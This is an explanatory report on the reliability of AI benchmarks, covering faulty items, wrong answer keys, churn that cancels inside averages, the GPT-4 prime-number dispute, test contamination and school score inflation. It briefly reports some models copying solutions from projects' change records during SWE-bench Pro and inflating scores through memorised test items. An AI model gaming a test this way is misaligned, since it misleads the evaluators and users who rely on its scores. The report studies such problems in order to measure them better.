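Epoch audited its own benchmark, and outsiders can check few of the corrections because only 12 problems are public. The model rankings stayed similar after the corrections. Under the formula, this is expected when the faults affect every system equally, because every score is multiplied by the same 1 − e.

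Faults can affect some systems more than others. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after other researchers corrected the benchmark. The top scores on GSM8K are close together, so a few items can decide a model's rank. A scoring program that marks one model's number format as wrong can also lower only that model's score. When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored on HELM, a public leaderboard, they found that about 30 were invalid and about 28 of those had grading faults. An evaluator could have removed most of the false ceiling in that sample by changing only the scoring program.

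### Finding suspect items from the results

Few benchmark maintainers can pay several experts to read thousands of items, but they can use the response matrix to decide more cheaply which items to read first. On a sound item, strong systems succeed more often than weak ones. If a multiple-choice question with four options has a wrong key, success instead falls as ability rises, because a weak system that guesses will match the key about a quarter of the time, while a strong system will choose the true answer and almost never match it.

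Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a system by its average score. If that average contains all the information about the system's ability, the Rasch model follows, and no two items should be negatively correlated across systems. The researchers calculated each item's average correlation with the others and sent the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to expert reviewers. On the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). On GSM8K, the method also led an expert to 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

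The method can flag a sound item if the item needs a skill that the rest of the test does not, because systems that do well overall may lack that skill. The method also needs a varied group of systems, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more specific test for wrong keys. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these test how well models judge other models' answers, and three contain factual or mathematical questions. The item response model has the parameter d from the previous section, the highest chance of success that even an excellent system reaches. For each item, they fitted one curve with d fixed at 1 and another with d fixed at 0, and compared how well the two explained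 the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve fits better. As ability increases, the probability of success rises towards 1 if d is 1 and falls towards 0 if d is 0. A positive Δℓ therefore means stronger models are less likely to match the key.

Excluding items where the best answer was a matter of taste, 98% of the 100 items with the highest values had wrong keys, as did 95% of the top 200. These rates come mainly from labels by GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments of models that agreed and disagreed with the key, so they are not a count of errors confirmed by people. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but the ranking of items hardly changed when Land and Bikel removed it. GPT-5.4 might still label a wrong answer as correct if most strong models make the same mistake.

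Such mistakes are likely on questions with a tempting wrong option. Six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had positive values. Land and Bikel had assumed that all its keys were correct, because checking them requires specialist knowledge. On these items, weak models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so a person still has to read the question.

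The method also reveals little about items that every system fails. Land and Bikel excluded items with unanimous results from the fit and inspected by hand the 27 on which every generative model had disagreed with the key. A coding task whose tests require an unguessable function name may produce the same uniform failures as a very hard task. For such items, auditors have to examine the failed attempts, as OpenAI did.

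### Scores above the false ceiling

The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than the ceiling that either of OpenAI's reviews implies. The ceiling would be 72.6% with the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% with the engineers' count. If q is the share of faulty items that a system passes, then S = (1 − e)p + eq. Since p can't exceed 1,

q ≥ (S − (1 − e)) / e

The top system must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count. This suggests, but does not prove, that it had memorised the answers.

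A system can also pass a faulty task if its tests check too little and accept incomplete work. If these tasks are left out when calculating the ceiling, it rises to between 75% and 77%, still below the top score. A system can also guess an unstated name from the conventions in the surrounding code, and a more capable system may guess better. Or it may find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The reviewers may also have called some usable tasks broken.

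Background knowledge makes it harder still to infer that a model has seen the benchmark. One SWE-bench Verified problem, about the software Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. This shows prior knowledge of Django's later development, but a programmer who followed Django might know the same thing without having seen the benchmark.

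Agreement with wrong answer keys is more suspicious, because a more capable model should agree with them less often. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that scores answers for use in training other models, matched 78% of the suspect keys on the preference benchmarks, while its peers matched 38%. The model may have trained on the benchmark items, but it may also have learned the same flawed rule for judging answers from similar data. Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data and call the result "not proof of contamination". Showing memorisation requires more specific evidence than a score, such as a model reproducing the original repair word for word, which OpenAI observed on SWE-bench Verified.

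## How gains and losses cancel inside a stable average

A test with sound items and plenty of room above the current scores can still hide a change, because an update may improve some answers and spoil others. Suppose that, on a test of N items, a new version of a system solves g items that the old version failed, and fails l items that the old version solved. Then

Change in score = (g − l) / N

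Churn = (g + l) / N

Churn is the share of items on which performance changed in either direction. If a new version gains 110 items out of 1,000 and loses 90, its score rises by two points and churn is 20%. If it gains 20 and loses none, its score also rises by two points, but churn is only 2%. The scores alone are often consistent with a wide range of churn. If two versions both score 50%, for example, churn can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

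The idea comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues used "negative flip" for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. They argued that reducing negative flips can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error rate. Their training method gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) defines a positive flip as the reverse, an error that the new model corrects. Researchers are still looking for training methods that reduce negative flips, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

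### Flips in a model that has not changed

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed copies that need less memory and computing power. In most cases accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They were puzzled that gains and losses balanced so nearly. On a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. For gains and losses to balance, a model with 60% accuracy would have to be 4.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. This is plausible if the model has lower confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

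Some flips occur even when nobody has altered the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then repeated the run under different conditions:

| Condition | Churn | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 |
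| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit numbers only in the attention step and its memory | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| Model weights compressed to 4-bit numbers | 12.6% | −1.73 |

The first two rows show churn from tiny rounding differences in the computation. To judge the others, Kübler and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test, a method from 1947 for comparing two results on the same cases. It ignores items on which both runs agree and asks whether losses outnumber gains by more than a fair coin would produce. If there is no real difference in accuracy, the standard error of the change in score is

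SE = √(churn / N)

For the 8-bit model this is 0.19 points, so a change of 0.04 points could easily be due to chance. The model in the fourth row had almost the same churn, but the test clearly detected a decline, with about 1,240 losses against 1,040 gains.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that the 8-bit model gives no cause for concern about accuracy and that an alarm based on churn alone might be false. They also found no significant drop on any single benchmark. Still, the model gained about 1,100 items and lost about 1,100, several times as many as the rerun did. McNemar's test can't show whether the losses fell on one kind of task, because it compares only the total gains and losses.

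Churn therefore has to be compared with how often results flip when the same model is rerun. If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50%. When Kübler and colleagues added moderate randomness to the model's answers, about 20% of results on MMLU-Pro flipped between runs. Some researchers now subtract these background flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and changes in the software or batching.

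### Ten attempts at each item

Subtracting a background rate corrects the total, but identifying which items really changed requires several attempts per item. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The study treats each benchmark item as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements.

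He used 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and registered his hypotheses before collecting data. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The index takes five steps:

1. Run each version ten times on every item and record the share of correct answers, p.
2. Split the ten results at random into two halves of five and correlate the halves across items. Repeat this 1,000 times, adjust for the full ten attempts and take the median as the reliability, r. It was 0.973 for Llama 3.
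3. Calculate each version's standard error of measurement, SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r). It was 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
4. Combine the two into the standard error of a difference, √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide the item's change in p by that figure. Cacioli counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For the Llama pair, a reliable change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, which requires at least two more correct answers in ten. The threshold for the Qwen pair is 0.107, which also requires at least two.

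| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Churn on all 2,000 items | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Items excluded at floor or ceiling | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Analysable items | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved, of analysable items | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably deteriorated, of analysable items | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| No reliable change, of analysable items | 37.9% | 14.1% |

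Items at floor or ceiling are those that both versions always failed or always solved. On the remaining items, improvements only modestly outnumbered deteriorations.

The cancellation is also visible in the same data without any threshold. Analysable items moved up or down by an average of 0.31 in the Llama pair and 0.67 in the Qwen pair. Spread over all 2,000 items, Llama's net gain of 1.6 points consisted of gains of about 8.2 points and losses of about 6.6. Qwen's net gain of 2.8 points consisted of gains of about 12.3 and losses of about 9.5. Sampling noise inflates both the gains and the losses, but it would have to be very large to account for most of the Qwen figures.

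The two models also got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where it had about two reliable improvements for every three deteriorations. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, where it had four improvements for every five deteriorations. Separate scores for each subject would have revealed both losses, which is why reporting by stratum is useful.

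Testing each item only once identified changes much less accurately. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared his classification with one answer per item at temperature zero, the setting at which a model gives its most likely answer. This single-attempt test missed 179 of the 425 items with a reliable change, or 42%. If a model's success rate on an item falls from 90% to 60%, for example, its most likely answer may well remain correct. The test also flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83, or 25%, showed no reliable change. Cacioli's abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged items, but the 83 items are 25% of flagged items and about 5% of unchanged items.

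### How far to trust the item counts

The high churn among analysable items comes partly from how Cacioli selected them. Llama 3 always failed or always solved 1,430 items, and he excluded the 1,048 on which the newer version had the same result. He kept the other 382 only because the newer version's results differed. Those 382 are 40% of the analysable items for Llama, and the equivalent share for Qwen is 56%. The churn figures for the whole benchmark avoid this problem.

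Selection also helps explain why items with low initial scores mostly improved and those with high initial scores mostly deteriorated. In the Llama pair, 163 of the low-scoring items reliably improved and none deteriorated. An item that starts at zero can't get worse, and a better set of ten attempts tends to follow an unusually bad one. Cacioli calls this regression toward the middle and points out that it can't explain why one family got worse in physics and the other in law.

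A more serious weakness is that the index uses one standard error for every item. Items on which the model always gives the same result lower that error, making it too small for items on which results vary. If both versions would solve an item half the time, two sets of ten attempts differ by at least two correct answers about 50% of the time, so the index would flag about half of such items even though nothing had changed. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between items, but reports that using separate standard errors by difficulty flagged even more changes.

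Large shifts are safer evidence of real change than small ones. On an unchanged item, chance produces a difference of four or more correct answers in ten at most about 12% of the time. Of the reliably changed items, 301 Llama items (71%) and 472 Qwen items (84%) shifted by at least that much, or about 15% and 24% of the whole benchmark. Even on the least favourable assumption, noise would explain only about 110 of these Llama items and 75 of these Qwen items.

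The Llama counts are inconsistent, however. Churn of 21.3% on 2,000 items is 426 items, but Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among analysable items, a total of 591. The difference affects his check against chance, in which he shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 229 changes in a given direction. The counts of 321 and 270 exceed that limit, but the churn figure implies only about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below it. For Qwen, the 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the limit of 299, while the 254 deteriorations did not.

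Tossing a coin for the direction of each change, with 426 and 560 changed items, would produce almost exactly those limits. If the shuffles worked that way, they tested whether changes favoured one direction, not whether there were more changes than noise would produce. In that case, the size of the shifts is better evidence of real churn than the shuffling test. The study also covers only two pairs of small, compressed models on one benchmark, so churn in the leading models could be higher or lower.

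### The prime-number collapse

The best-known dispute about cancelling changes concerns ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On one task, judging whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

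Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability r. It is right with probability r on primes and 1 − r on composites. If a share m of the items are prime, its score is

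S = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)

and a change in its default answer changes the score by

ΔS = (2m − 1)Δr

If a model's default answer changes from "prime" to "composite", the rate at which it answers "prime" might fall from 97.6% to 2.4% for primes and composites alike. Its score would then fall by 95.2 points on a test made up only of primes, and by 47.6 points on a test with three primes for every composite. On a test with as many composites as primes, the score would not change, although at least 95% of the individual results would.

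Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composites. The results below combine both editions. The figures for composites are calculated from the other two columns, assuming the results for primes stayed the same.

| Version | Primes only | Composites only | Equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
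| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The change was visible in the equal mix here because the March version of GPT-4 correctly labelled many of the composites. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30, so that a model could not identify them from the last digit. On an equal mix of primes and these harder composites, both versions of GPT-4 would have scored about 50%.

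Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and that only their behaviour had changed. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in its long initial training, while later fine-tuning affects whether it displays them. Their harder test is consistent with this, but the revised data make the case less clear for ordinary numbers. A prompt to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy did not improve. Its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. The model may have kept the skill, but developers who relied on that prompt lost the benefit of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability.

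A single answer can also contain both a gain and a loss. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the grader could not run. With those marks removed, 70% of the June version's answers passed, up from 52% for the earlier version. If the marks had spoiled only about a quarter of the correct answers, the score would have stayed at about 52% and hidden both changes.

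On a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Churn, the share of answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right, was lower because the 27.9% also includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

### Cancelling across whole benchmarks

A combined score for several benchmarks adds another level at which changes can cancel. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four families of open models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks related to trust. They used 200 items from each benchmark and averaged the results over three prompts. These are the scores for the first two generations of Gemma:

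| Benchmark | Subject | First generation | Second generation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 44.8% | 35.2% | −9.6 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 31.7% | 30.3% | −1.4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising toxic text | 62.7% | 68.3% | +5.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 55.5% | 51.2% | −4.3 |
| XSTest | Which requests to refuse | 64.2% | 77.8% | +13.6 |
| Average | | 51.8% | 52.6% | +0.8 |

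A buyer who saw only the average would have missed the loss on TruthfulQA and the larger gain on XSTest. Such an average also mixes different kinds of safety, which can hide a change in hazard even when each benchmark works well.

Four model families, each updated twice and scored on five benchmarks, give 40 transitions. The trust score changed by an average of 8.0 points, ignoring direction, and fell in 47.5% of transitions. Some models also grew between generations, but updates that kept the model the same size still changed the score by an average of 7.7 points. A trust score for one generation was therefore poor evidence about the next.

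To judge the role of chance, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models that did not change between generations. The average movement in the simulation was 2.2 points, and the observed movement was 3.6 times as large. They present this ratio as a measure of size, not a significance test, because the simulation treats every score as independent. The real scores were not independent. Each generation faced the same items, which reduces the noise in a comparison, and the three prompts probably produced related errors, which increases it. Each middle generation also appears in two transitions, so consecutive transitions share scores.

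The comparison also does not show what caused the changes or whether the models became less trustworthy. Training data, fine-tuning and prompt formats changed along with the models. Four of the five tests differed from the benchmarks' standard form, and two of them used answer labels that the researchers derived by simple rules. No model had more than 12 billion parameters.

Fan and colleagues kept only the total score for each test, so their data don't show which answers changed from one model generation to the next. Mistral's three generations scored 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0% on TruthfulQA, but they may have answered different questions correctly.

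## How prior exposure to test items holds a score up

A model can also keep its score because it or its developers had already seen the test items or close variants of them. Researchers call this exposure, or contamination. The most direct route is through training data, since developers collect text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. A filter that searches for exact copies will miss translated or reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4. A model can also benefit from having seen a question's template, even when the names and numbers are new.

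Repeated selection can raise a score even if no test item enters the training data. A developer who builds many versions of a model, scores them all on one test and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. On a 500-item test with a true success rate of 80%, that is about 3.6 percentage points. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a press report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. A whole field can do the same over years by keeping the methods that score well on a shared test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* lists this among critics' standard complaints about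 benchmarks.

### What memorised answers add

Let m be the share of items that a model has memorised and p the share of other items that it solves. If it always gets the memorised items right, its score is

S = m + (1 − m)p

Suppose an old version of a model has seen none of a test's 1,000 items and solves 80% of them. The new version solves only 72% of unfamiliar problems, but it has memorised the answers to 290 of the items. It solves about 511 of the other 710, so it also scores about 80%. Users who bring new problems see the failure rate rise from 20% to 28%, while the published score stays the same.

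Memorising a fraction m of the test raises the score by only m(1 − p), because the model would have solved a fraction p of those items anyway. Memorising 29% of the test adds 8 points if p is 72%, but only 1.5 points if p is 95%. A strong model may therefore do almost as well on new questions as on old ones even if it has memorised many of the old ones. The formula assumes that memorised items are as difficult as the rest. If the new version had memorised only items it would otherwise fail, 8% of the test would be enough to hide the same 8-point decline.

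### The same schools on a familiar and an unfamiliar test

Education researchers measured this kind of inflation decades before language models. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade students in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district published each school's results, so schools had a strong reason to prepare for the test. The district used a commercial test, "Test C", until 1986 and then switched to another, "Test B". In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools.

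The results are in grade equivalents, so a mathematics score of 4.3 is typical of a student three months into fourth grade. The national median for third-graders at the time of the test was 3.7.

| Year | Test | Median school in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, first official year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, official | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

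Official scores were almost the same in 1986 and 1990, but the score on the old test had fallen by about four months. Test C's norms were also seven years older than Test B's. With norms of similar age, the 1990 score on Test C was 3.7, six months below the official result. The drop since 1986 shows that the official scores overstated how well students would do on a test for which nobody had prepared them. It does not prove that students knew less mathematics, because schools had prepared for Test C in 1986 and that score was probably inflated too.

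Koretz and colleagues checked other explanations. The share of minority students in the typical school had changed by less than two percentage points. Students might have tried less hard on a test that did not count, so the researchers gave 136 of them a parallel form of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official test. The median mathematics score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official test. Practice could have offset a lack of effort, but the close match makes poor motivation an unlikely explanation for a six-month gap.

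The students kept their advantage on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same design, but lost it on a test of a different design. This shows that they had not simply memorised the official questions. If evaluators write new items for an AI model by closely imitating the old ones, its score may stay just as inflated for the same reason.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the content of Test B in other formats, such as open-ended questions. To adjust for the harder formats, they used students in two other districts to put the two tests on one scale. Students in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading. The reading evidence was less consistent, since the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C in 1990.

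*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study names neither the district nor the tests. The omission is understandable, since Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared political consequences if it were identified. But outsiders could not check the results against the tests.

### Audit items inside the regular test

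A separate audit test is often unavailable, may use a different scale and may not motivate students. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) therefore proposed embedding audit items in the regular test. If students improve on the regular items but not on the audit items, the gain is suspect.

Some audit items cover content that the regular test leaves out. They detect what Koretz and Béguin call reallocation, where teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones. Students really do improve on the tested topics, but the total score no longer represents the whole subject. Other audit items test the same content in a different style, to detect coaching on details of the test. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam advised students to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem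 usually had whole-number answers. A triangle with other proportions would show whether students could use the theorem.

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test:

| Audit items | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the first edition, then unchanged | On the same scale as the regular items | Designers must guess what teachers will coach, and coaches can learn the items |
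| Several sets in the first edition, used in turn | Harder to coach | Needs a larger and more varied supply of items |
| Added after some years | Can target coaching that has already appeared | Scores may already be inflated |
| Some at the start, more later | The early items link the later ones to the original scale | Takes up more of the test and fails if coaching reaches the early items |
| Added later and calibrated on students elsewhere | Avoids calibrating on coached students | Costly, and the other students may have a different curriculum or make less effort |

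Adding audit items late is risky because of linking, which puts different editions of a test on one scale using items they share. If coaching has made those items easier, linking counts the higher scores as greater ability. The new audit items then look harder than they are, so students' poor results on them seem normal. Late audit items can still show that score inflation is worse in some schools than in others.

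*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of such assessments, which used mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had found inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many cases, despite severe biases against finding inflation.

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses Koretz's argument that validity evidence from low-stakes testing can't justify using a test for accountability. Schmon similarly argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about AI systems with different optimisation histories. A study that validated a benchmark may no longer apply once developers start training for it.

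### Language models on old and new questions

In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. This was an early warning that prior exposure could raise scores, though nobody had established that the two sets were equally difficult.

In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems designed to closely resemble those in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models scored about the same on both sets. This is good evidence that they could solve new problems of that kind, but weak evidence that they had not memorised the old ones, because memorising adds little to a score that is already high.

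A cleaner comparison tests the same model before and after exposure. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with ten models that showed no sign of exposure under three detection methods. They trained each model on the items of five benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. Mild exposure was one pass through the items mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensive exposure was three passes through the items alone. One benchmark, RepliQA, contains questions about fictional people and places, so the models could not already have known the answers.

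Results changed on 29% of the RepliQA items after mild exposure and on 40% after intensive exposure. Sun and colleagues report that models still answered correctly more than 90% of the items they had got right before, so most changes must have been from wrong to right. If that figure holds for RepliQA, the average score rose by at least 13 points in the mild condition and 27 in the intensive one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, only 8% and 13% of results changed. The experiment shows how much exposure can change the scores of models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, but not how much exposure commercial models have had.

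### Stable rankings and falling scores

*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul's workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. Finding out which system is better requires only a consistent ranking, but finding out what a system can do requires evidence that its performance extends beyond the benchmark's own kind of task.

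Paul predicts that rewording items will preserve rankings, while changing the structure of the task will make scores collapse. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rankings of comparable models correlated with their rankings on the original questions at a Kendall's τ above 0.9. But scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and the ranking did not change. Scores also fell from 84.6% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on the interactive tasks of ARC-AGI-3, though these two figures appear to come from different systems, and newer systems have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3.

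Harder tasks alone could produce this pattern. In the Rasch model, making every item harder by the same amount lowers all the scores but leaves the expected ranking unchanged. A shift of 1.5 units turns 93.9% into 77.8%, and a shift of 7.3 units turns 84.6% into 0.37%. SWE-bench Pro also has longer tasks than its predecessor, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of them are broken. Success on the older tests did not extend to the newer ones, but the lower scores do not show that exposure was the reason.

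The high score on SWE-bench Verified is a better reason to suspect exposure. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. A system that scores 93.9% solves about 470, so it must have passed at least 52 of the faulty ones. As with the top score on SWE-bench Pro, this suggests memorisation but does not prove it.

The 1991 school study suggests how to separate difficulty from exposure. An evaluator can give both the old and new tests to systems that could not have seen the old items, such as models trained before the old test was released. The drop in their scores from the old test to the new one estimates how much harder the new test is, and any further drop in the suspect system's score points to exposure. Checking whether systems rank the same on both tests can't replace this comparison, because exposure that inflates every system's score by a similar amount leaves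 the ranking unchanged.

### How many items an exposure audit needs

An auditor without access to the training data can look for traces of exposure in a model's behaviour. For example, a model may assign an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a question it has seen. The auditor compares the suspect items with control items that the model has definitely not seen. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how many items such an audit needs. If x is the exposed share of the test, and d is the average difference between seen and unseen items in standard deviations, then

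n ≈ (2.49 / (x × d))²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting exposure and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Halving the exposed share quadruples the number of items required.

To measure d, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on items from a reading test, using four copies of each item. The table shows their formula applied to the average results.

| What the model saw | d | Items needed if 29% are exposed | If 10% are exposed | If 1% are exposed |
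|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 72 | 610 | 61,000 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 150 | 1,300 | 126,000 |
| Same words in a different order | 0.44 | 380 | 3,200 | 319,000 |

Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace. Even when training included exact copies of test items, an audit of a 500-item benchmark would reliably detect the exposure only if it covered more than about 11% of the items. For a 40-item benchmark such as CyBench, the threshold is about 39%, so the audit could easily miss the 29% exposure that hid the decline in the earlier example.

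These numbers are optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues tested the formula in nine settings that passed their checks, audits designed for an 80% chance of detection achieved between 1% and 74%. The formula relies on an approximation that may fail for small samples. Choosing the sample size by simulating the actual audit worked better. It gave detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight settings but produced no recommended sample size in the ninth. All their experiments used small open models and required the probabilities that the model assigned to words. Outsiders usually can't get suitable control items for a closed commercial model.

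Other detection methods have a poor record too. Shihab and colleagues cite a study by Zarzecki and colleagues of 25 models, in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. An auditor who finds "no evidence of exposure" should therefore also state the smallest share of exposed test items the audit could have detected.

### Rewriting the items

Evaluators can reword the questions so that memorised answers help less, instead of trying to detect exposure. Sun and colleagues tested 20 rewording methods against two requirements, fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of items on which an unexposed model gets the same result before and after rewording. Resistance is the share of reworded items on which a model gets the same result before and after exposure to the originals. They compared results item by item because a model can get the same overall score while getting different items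 right.

The results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, show the conflict between the two requirements:

| Version of the items | Fidelity | Resistance, mild exposure | Resistance, intensive exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 68.6% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| New questions that require analysis | 66.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

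Replacing words with synonyms barely helped. New questions resisted exposure well, but even a model that had never seen the originals often got different results on them. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction became a comparison with other reactions. In another, a rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added that the voter was in the United States, which made the answer in the key wrong. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve the questions' meaning had significantly better resistance than the unchanged items on all five benchmarks. The four methods that generate new questions had significantly better resistance on both benchmarks where they were tested, but their fidelity was low. No method combined high fidelity with high resistance overall.

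Further training can change some results even without memorisation, so a resistance below 100% may not be entirely due to exposure. High values can also mislead. Translation into Chinese achieved 96% fidelity and 97% resistance on RepliQA, but a model that failed nearly every question in both languages would also score high on both measures.

### Secret items and outside scrutiny

Keeping items secret protects them better than rewording does, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it closes only one of five routes to exposure. A private genomics test may draw on published case reports that the model has read. A forecasting test may concern an event that happened before the model's training ended. New items may follow a familiar template, and a model with web access may find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 documents and found none that addressed all five routes,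 although their coders often disagreed about which routes applied.

Secret tests also require trust in whoever runs them. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also supplies training data to AI developers. Similar patterns in the test and the training data could give those developers an advantage. Testing can expose the items too, because an evaluator who uses a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the model's provider, which may record it.

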